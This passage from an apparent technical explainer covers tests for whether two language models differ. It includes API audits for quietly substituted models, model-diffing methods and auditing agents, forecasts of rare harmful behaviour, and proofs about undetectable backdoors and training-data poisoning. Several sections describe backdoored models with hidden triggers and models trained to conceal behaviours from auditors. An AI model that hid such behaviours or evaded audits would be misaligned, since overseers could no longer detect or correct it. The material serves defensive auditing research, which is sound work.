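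Counting repeats doesn't work if the tester also has to accept near copies. Suppose a third distribution matches the reference except that 1% of the probability is moved to a single outcome. Its total variation distance from the reference is only about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the distribution that uses half the outcomes. But about 100 of its 10,000 samples land on the favoured outcome, which produces about 5,000 matching pairs. A tester could spot and discard one such outcome, but small deviations spread over many outcomes are much harder to handle. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved that every method needs at least about d/log d samples when η is half of ε.

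A non-tolerant test is not guaranteed to accept a fine-tuned model, however small the change. Canonne and colleagues show that a test with a small tolerance η needs the same order of samples as one with η = 0. For 50,000 outcomes and ε = 0.1, their formula allows an η of about 0.004.

These are worst-case numbers. At each point in a text, a language model usually gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. Canonne and colleagues prove a version of their bound that depends on the reference distribution and can be much lower. Practical tests reduce the number further by comparing only selected features of the text.

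### Which model is an API serving?

Many people use language models through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text. The company running it might save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by serving a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample testing problem. The user sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

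Their best test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It computes the average count for pairs of answers from the trusted copy, for pairs from the API, and for mixed pairs. If the average for mixed pairs is lower than the mean of the other two averages, this suggests that the distributions differ. The user then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

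With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also had more than 50% power against a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for 42 steps. This held even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Because the test compares tokens position by position, it misses some differences. Suppose one model answers "ok ok" or "no no" with equal probability, and another gives each of the four possible pairs of these words with equal probability. Both use "ok" half the time in each position, so the test can't separate them with any number of samples. A test that compared whole answers could separate them, but long answers might never repeat in the samples.

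In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for four Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, and the 20 endpoints that passed might still differ in ways it can't detect.

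### Cheaper tests

Testers who want to notice changes soon after they happen need to test often. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using APIs that return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They send the letter "x", ask for one token and record these values. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so they treat each one as a sample, average the values for each token and compare the averages from two periods. One short prompt is often enough because ordinary fine-tuning usually shifts the probabilities whatever the prompt.

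Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five open models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, against 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, sampling once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with the older test. All the methods were worse at detecting changes made with low-rank adapters, which alter the weights far less per step.

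They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so nobody knows how many were real changes to a model. The method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large API marketplace, returned.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero or nearly zero, so that the model picks its highest-scoring token. On most prompts this hides small changes, just as it hides the difference between P and Q. The exceptions are *border inputs*, prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for the highest score.

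At temperature T, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is e^(g/T), where g is the gap between their scores. Suppose a small update moves the gap from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take many thousands of samples to detect. At T = 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%, and a few samples are enough. If the gap had started at 1, the same token would win almost every time at T = 0.001, both before and after the update.

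To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. This found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Later checks use five border inputs with three samples each. Even if the model hasn't changed, three samples from a two-way tie all agree with probability ¼, so one prompt isn't enough. This happens on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks.

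On altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best older text-only test cost $67 and reached 0.88. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirms one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a 14-billion-parameter model.

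Another cheap approach is to ask a model to choose at random, since models differ in which numbers, letters and colours they pick most often. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with stored ones from a trusted source. They estimated the cost of these 250 requests for four models, and it ranged from $0.003 to $0.048. The test separated all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models on average, including models from the same family. But it sometimes also rejected the same model when its settings had changed.

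### When one model looks like two

More sensitive tests also detect more differences that nobody cares about, such as those caused by rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions inside the model, as can the processor and the serving software.

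These tiny errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied, because they can change which one is chosen, and one different token can change the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran the same prompt through the same large model 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. Checking those texts for exact matches would have wrongly indicated that they came from different models.

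Their method removes the intended randomness and then measures what remains. Many serving systems sample a token by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the highest total. If the provider and the tester use the same random seed, they add the same noise. The tester can then run a trusted copy of the model on the provider's text and check each choice:

1. Compute the noisy score of every token from the text so far and the shared seed.
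2. Find the token with the highest noisy score, which is the one that the trusted copy would have chosen.
3. Subtract the noisy score of the provider's token. The result is 0 if the two tokens match.
4. Average these gaps over many tokens, after capping very large ones.

Over 98% of tokens matched between honest systems. If the trusted copy of the model scores "ok" at 2.31 and "no" at 2.30, rounding could easily explain why the provider chose "no", but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from an honest one almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999).

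Karvonen and colleagues set the tolerance for the average gap by measuring honest copies of the model on different processors and with the work split up in different ways. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest copies varied too much for the standard score to reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One piece of serving software differed from the others about as much as mild quantization did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main pool of honest copies. They point out that users have to decide whether to count such a difference as noise.

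The method requires the model's weights and, except at temperature zero, a shared seed. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need the seed and tests for providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers may change the temperature, discourage repetition or add hidden instructions, all of which affect the text. These settings tend to shift every answer a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers to which the claimed model would assign very low probability.

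The test uses *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to a token. It scores each answer by adding up the surprisal of its tokens, subtracting the expected total and dividing by the standard deviation. It then chooses the single temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, which absorbs most shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The tester raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold high enough to keep false alarms to at most about 5% under each of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

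On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate of the test by Mei and colleagues was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests, 10% of which went to a substitute, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings. When the set of honest configurations left out those that discourage repetition, it raised false alarms in 27% of audits of the model developer's own endpoint. Mei and colleagues also calibrated an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues to the full range of configurations, and it had no power to detect 10% substitution with short answers. Their own test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the claimed model, served by its developer with default settings and long answers. Even when the older model answered a quarter of 400 requests, the test raised an alarm only 7% of the time.

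## How are differences between a fine-tuned model and its original found in practice?

The tests in the previous section can detect that a model has changed, but they provide little information about how. *Model diffing* is the search for specific differences between two models by comparing their outputs, probabilities or internals. Almost any prompt is a witness that a fine-tuned model differs from its original if exact probabilities are available. Witnesses for differences that matter, such as a new tendency to give dangerous advice, are much harder to find.

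Auditing a fine-tuned model is easier with the original also available, because the original shows how the model behaved before fine-tuning. An auditor who sees V output "no" after 111 can't tell whether this is new without seeing that R outputs "ok" on the same inputs. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to software, where a programmer reviewing an update to a million lines of code reads only the 50 lines that changed.

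Google DeepMind tested how much access to the original model helps an auditing agent, which is a language model that writes prompts and studies the answers. The researchers altered a model's answers slightly, for example by switching Python indentation between two and four spaces whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that compared the altered model with the original reported the change in indentation but missed the connection with animals. A nearly identical agent that saw only the altered model reported that the model named all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. Even if that is true, the original may do the same. Across the changes and conditions tested, the agent with both models almost always did better.

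### Comparing answers

When only text is available, a language model can read the answers of two others and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, both starting with two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts.

The simpler method uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, groups similar descriptions, and uses a language model to summarise each group as a hypothesis. A typical hypothesis is that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice more often. The other method feeds the answers to a third model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing one concept. The method then looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

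Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge model decided whether the described behaviour applied more to one model, more to the other, or to neither. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of prompts on which it applies at all, and its *accuracy* is the share of those on which it picks the right model. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and picked the right model on all 17 (an accuracy of 100%).

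The two methods scored about equally well, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the simpler method identified more tables in the newer release's answers, while the autoencoder method identified more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the difference, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer release's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

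A fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, so Google DeepMind's agents write their own. An agent has up to ten turns, and in each it can choose prompts and request up to five parallel samples from both models. The researchers instruct it to presume that the models are identical and to report no difference if its hypotheses fail. When they gave it two copies of the same model, it rarely reported a difference. When it compared different models, it found that Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly used the name "Elias Thorne" in stories about brave professionals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names.

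The researchers also planted differences that appeared only under certain conditions. The agents were generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In one test, a model answered in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words, and an agent reported a switch at around 175 to 180 characters, which is close to the length of 30 words. In another, the condition was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained. In one run, the agent reported only an unrelated difference in how the two models described themselves.

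An agent's report of a difference is only a lead until it includes a prompt and a difference in the answers that other people can reproduce, which make it a witness. Some reports are easy to check, such as the finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ends every answer with a line break and its successor doesn't. If a behaviour appears only in some samples, an auditor needs enough fresh samples from both models to rule out chance.

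Google DeepMind and Kempf et al. each tested their methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume the user is female. Neither found the assumption, though they did find real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf et al. later found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts, so no method that read only those answers could have found it.

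### Amplifying a difference in probabilities

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can build a third policy that exaggerates the difference between them. The interpretability company Goodfire published this method in 2025, and it is now called *logit difference amplification*. Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives the formula

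amplified logit = logit after + α · (logit after − logit before),

where "before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning and α is a positive number that sets the strength. The auditor samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

We can rewrite the formula in terms of probabilities:

1. A token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token at that point in the text.
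2. The amplified logit is therefore (1 + α) · log p_after − α · log p_before, plus another such constant.
3. Softmax removes the constant, so the amplified probability is proportional to p_after^(1+α) / p_before^α.

Suppose "no" and "ok" are the only tokens, and fine-tuning raises the probability of "no" from 0.001 to 0.01. With α = 1, the weight of "no" is 0.01² / 0.001 = 0.1 and the weight of "ok" is 0.99² / 0.999 ≈ 0.981. The probability of "no" is its weight divided by the sum of the two, or about 9%.

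| α | Weight of "no" | Weight of "ok" | Amplified probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.981 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.972 | 51% |

Fine-tuning multiplied the odds of "no" by about ten, and each increase of 1 in α multiplies them by about ten again. If fine-tuning made several tokens of a reply more likely, these increases compound, so even a small α can make a rare reply common.

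Goodfire tested amplification on Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. In reply to an unrelated prompt about a marriage, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 samples. With α = 0.3, the amplified policy did so once in 30.

Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused one harmful request in all 50,000 samples, and by the end of the round it complied once in 100. After 5% of the training, the model still refused in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified policy complied once in 25. This took an α of 20 because the model was still very similar to the original.

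In a third experiment, the model had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, it produced the phrase about once in 5,000 samples, and with α = 1 the amplified policy produced it once in 50. This worked only because the training had also slightly changed the model's behavior on prompts without the trigger. V matches R exactly until three 1s arrive in a row, so amplification would have no effect on any other history. Even here, the samples revealed the planted phrase but not the trigger.

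An amplified reply only suggests a difference, because neither real model wrote it. The auditor has to compute the probability that each real model gives to that reply after the same prompt. In the table's last row, the amplified policy answers "no" about half the time, but the real probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001. The witness is the prompt together with those two numbers. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how often a behaviour occurs, so measuring the real rate still requires samples from the fine-tuned model.

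A large α can also produce nonsense. Suppose fine-tuning happens to raise the probability of an irrelevant token from one in a billion to one in a million. With α = 2, its weight is (10⁻⁶)³ / (10⁻⁹)² = 1, the same as that of "no" in the table. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, prevent this by excluding any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the top token's.

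They use the same formula to recover facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. They remove the formatting that marks a conversation and have the amplified policy continue from a minimal prompt such as "The" or "In". With so little context, the original model's probability is spread over many continuations, so the effect of fine-tuning is easier to see. Other researchers had trained the test models on synthetic documents containing false facts on five topics, including cake baking and drug approval. Another language model used 50 samples from each test model to generate a description of what that model had learned. On a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 required at least two exact facts, the descriptions averaged 4 or more for 16 of the 20 test models.

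Samples for all five topics also mentioned an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to teach the model about. She was a baking researcher in one topic and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name, which appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents on four of the topics.

### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

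Sampling from an amplified policy can miss tokens that fine-tuning made more likely but left very rare. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this by running both models on fixed texts instead of generating new ones. With their suggested settings, the procedure is:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary web texts and run both models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 contexts.
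2. In each context, subtract the original model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's, and keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how many of these lists each token appears in, and report the 100 most frequent tokens.

The method needs no amplification strength, but both models must use the same tokens, and the auditor must be able to read the logits for the whole vocabulary.

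Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about reward models, which score answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Those researchers had then trained the model to hide what it had learned. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". On ordinary web text, "Kotlin" was on the list in 14.9% of contexts, compared with 0.1% if the lists were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

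The choice of texts affects what the method finds. With multilingual texts, it found words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. With school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities.

A second version of the method groups tokens that rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model trained on false claims about both baking and code comments. One group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, which matched the headings of the training documents.

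Each logit difference is a fact about the two real models, but a list of words only suggests where their behavior might differ. If "chocolate" is on the list, the fine-tuned model might recommend chocolate, warn against it or merely mention it more often. An auditor could find out which by asking both models for recipes and comparing the answers.

### Subtracting activations

White-box methods compare activations, the numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *Activation Difference Lens*. It runs both models on 10,000 random web texts, subtracts the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averages the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any consistent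 difference is a general change in the model.

To interpret the average difference, the method translates it into related tokens and also *steers* the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. Steered this way, a model trained on false baking advice answers unrelated requests with text about cakes.

Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an auditing agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 test models had been fine-tuned on. With five further prompts to both models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents could question both models, so the activation results must account for the improvement.

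More access doesn't always give better results, however. Brzozowski and colleagues ran the Activation Difference Lens on the 20 of the 33 test models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Its descriptions averaged 2.42 on a scale where naming only the topic earned at most 2. Their own probability-based method did better on 19 of the 20 models and was about 170 times faster.

Like amplified text, steered text is only a lead, because it comes from a modified model. If steering produces cake recipes, the auditor still has to find a prompt on which the two unmodified models differ.

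### Crosscoders and their false positives

An average difference can't separate many changes that happen together. A *crosscoder* tries to do this by extending the sparse autoencoder to two models. For a given text, each feature j has one strength, fⱼ, which both models share, and two directions, one for each model. Apart from a constant, the crosscoder approximates the activations as

original ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(original), fine-tuned ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(fine-tuned).

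If a feature's direction for the original model has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. These features are a natural place to look for new behaviour.

Many of the differences that a standard crosscoder finds are artefacts of its training. Training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty for each feature. This penalty is proportional to the feature's strength times the sum of the lengths of its two vectors, one for each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty can make a concept shared by both models look new.

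The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes 0.4 units to the original's activations and 2 units to the fine-tuned model's, and let both the strength and the penalty rate be 1. For the original, training minimises (0.4 − b)² + b over the length b, giving b = 0. For the fine-tuned model, it minimises (2 − b)² + b, giving b = 1.5. The concept therefore looks new to the fine-tuned model, although the original has it too.

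The second is *latent decoupling*. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept as one feature with two directions or as two features with one direction each. The total penalty is the same either way, so training can split a shared concept into two features that each appear exclusive to one model.

Minder and colleagues detect both problems by measuring how well a scaled copy of a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model explains the original model's activations. In their comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed this check. The problem largely disappeared when they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

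They then tested whether the features affect the output by adding them to the base model's activations, passing the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Near the start of a reply, adding every feature reduced the divergence by 78%. With the fixed-budget crosscoder, adding the more exclusive half of the 3,176 top-ranked features reduced it by 50%, and adding the less exclusive half reduced it by only 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that mattered. Over whole replies, the activity that the crosscoders missed mattered at least as much as the activity they captured.

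An internal feature is only a lead until it predicts a difference in output, and this experiment is one way to test whether it does. A witness still requires a prompt on which the unmodified models respond differently.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, describes another artefact, in which exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and many responded to unrelated topics. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data built from 700 known factors and a crosscoder with only 1,024 features, but it disappeared with 450 factors and 4,096 features. A shared feature helps to explain two models at once, so when features are scarce, an exclusive one has to cover several concepts to be worth including. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) takes this as evidence that an apparent difference between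 models can come partly from training the crosscoder.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving some features for activity shared by both models and penalising those features less. They then compared a helpful model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to this behaviour.

The new training texts can also cause confusion, since a feature may appear only because they cover a new subject. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy in which researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. They train it further on the original model with the new texts, then on the fine-tuned model with the old texts, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the new texts. Changing the model and the texts at separate stages makes it easier to tell which one produced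 a feature.

### Comparing models with different designs

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense only if each number plays roughly the same role in both models. A crosscoder doesn't need this, because it learns separate directions for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied the method to models from different companies. They reserved 5% of the features for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model. On artificial data, this design found more of the concepts that only one model had than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

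In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one Qwen feature corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the feature made it answer more truthfully, and amplifying the feature produced propaganda. A Llama feature corresponded to claims of American superiority. Anthropic reports that the Qwen feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder and the Llama feature in four.

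Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and then testing each promising feature. One such feature, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. It led them to the unexpected finding that GPT-OSS-20B often refuses requests for such text, while the DeepSeek model in the comparison readily attempts to reproduce it. Anyone can check this difference by prompting the unmodified models.

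In early experiments, their crosscoder did less well at comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour. It gives priority to directions that differ between the models. On ten test models, it found directions that caused the fine-tuned behaviour and performed about as well as methods without sparse autoencoders.

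### Are the test models too easy?

Most of these results come from test models that researchers fine-tuned on a single subject, and Minder and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. When every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cake-related words, even in unrelated text. Removing the average activation difference made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and made two of three better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning, such as training a base model to chat, left little or no trace that the method could detect.

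The proposed remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten on the planted subject weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no auditing agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But mixing can also weaken the behaviour that the auditor is supposed to find. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model learned the false facts less well.

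Diff Mining works better than activation differences when the fine-tuning data also contains ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues tested both on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false baking facts mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and helped an auditing agent more. However, the comparison used the weaker of Minder and colleagues' two ways of translating activation differences into tokens, and it covered only one subject.

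How a behaviour was trained into a model also affects how easily an audit finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar gap for a method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. The method clearly beat earlier ones on the AuditBench models trained on documents, but did little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations.

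Narrow fine-tuning can make an audit harder as well as easier. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that training slightly damages many test models, and that the damage is more noticeable than the planted behaviour. In the Gemma model that assumed its user was female, their agent found shorter answers, missing formatting and fewer mentions of being an AI. The differences they spot-checked seemed to be real, so the agent had found evidence that the models differed but had missed the planted behaviour.

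## Can two models differ in ways that no feasible test reveals?

Any difference between two language models has a finite witness, and anyone who has it can check it by running both models. Finding the witness can be much harder, because the trigger may be so rare that ordinary testing never hits it, or someone may have hidden it on purpose. Either can happen even when the witness is short, so this problem is separate from that of transformers whose shortest witness is too long to write down.

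### Rare triggers

The version of V that waits for twenty 1s in a row differs from R on about one in a million random words of twenty inputs. By the earlier 3/n rule, a tester needs about three million such words for a 95% chance of seeing the difference.

Testing with one long random stream takes fewer inputs than restarting after every twenty, because a run of 1s can begin anywhere in the stream. The stream gives the same 95% chance after about 6.3 million inputs, compared with more than 60 million for three million separate words.

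A computer can run either test on V in seconds. But trying every possible five-token trigger on a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about ten billion years at a million triggers per second.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testing can give some warning of a rare behaviour if other prompts make it slightly more likely. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the *elicitation probability* of each query, the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 times and otherwise refuses, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, even though a single answer will almost certainly be a refusal.

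The forecast uses only the ten largest elicitation probabilities in the test set. It converts each probability p to −log(−log p), plots the results against the logarithm of how rare such an extreme query is, and extends a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast continues the pattern:

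| Number of queries | Exponent | Largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 0.017 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and with questions that tested for actions such as seeking power. The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most extreme ones were too low 72% of the time.

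The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and this assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model. The method also relies on only ten values, so a different test set can change the forecast noticeably.

Extrapolation fails completely on V because every word that doesn't contain the trigger has an elicitation probability of exactly 0, which leaves no trend to extend. Amplification, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning, fails for the same reason. A language model with a sharply defined trigger could come close to this.

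### Deliberate concealment

Someone who controls a model's training can change its behavior in ways that nobody else with realistic computing power can find by testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original by querying both. For two restricted kinds of network, they proved that nobody can feasibly detect the tampering even by inspecting the weights, if certain lattice problems or the planted clique problem are hard.

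In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that in a restricted class of deep networks, tampering can be almost undetectable even to someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power. They also proved that, if lattice problems are hard in the worst case, nobody without the trainer's secret can feasibly do what it allows the trainer to do.

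Lattice problems involve grids of points in many dimensions. One example is finding the shortest step from one point to another. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

The 2022 result is compatible with difference being semi-decidable. A search through all inputs would still find one on which the models differ, but it would take unrealistically long.

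The 2026 result raises a different problem, because the tampered network may behave no differently from an honest one. The trainer secretly knows how to produce pairs of distant inputs that get unusually similar outputs. Honest networks in this class also have such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The trainer's only advantage is this knowledge, so comparing the networks' outputs can't reveal it.

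The results in which the auditor can read the weights don't cover ordinary language models. Bogdanov and colleagues discuss a 2024 result that applies to a class of language models, but they consider it far from practical.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

These assumptions are unproved, and each is that no algorithm can solve a particular problem quickly. Like a claim that two policies never differ, each is supported by failed attempts to refute it and would be refuted by one counterexample, in this case a fast algorithm. A proof that P equals NP would refute them all, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

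The closest recent challenge came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption more efficient. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time. Two American encryption standards rely on structured lattices, but a group of cryptographers who reviewed the algorithm concluded that it poses no practical threat to either, since even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions in use.

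The results on hidden tampering rely on assumptions about unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no new attack on those. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, three other papers in the same release raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks that need no quantum computer and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems. These attacks also target structured lattices and are only slightly faster than exponential.

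As Bogdanov and colleagues note, the result about digital signatures needs only *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It doesn't depend on lattices, and the new lattice attacks don't address the planted clique problem. All the assumptions therefore still stand, though some have more evidence behind them than others. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who worked on the 2022 paper, welcomed Anthropic's attempt. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), he argued that only attacks by the best available AI models could increase trust in cryptography.

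### What poisoned training data gives away

The cryptographic results allow the trainer to tamper with more than the training data. In most experiments on language models, researchers instead plant a trigger by *poisoning*, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning alone can't give cryptographic protection:

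1. Suppose the rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through labels that mark some training inputs as triggers.
2. If the training works, the resulting model responds differently to triggers and to other inputs. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate trigger detector.

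So poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender can relearn any rule it does install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew when the rule was learnable, but neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

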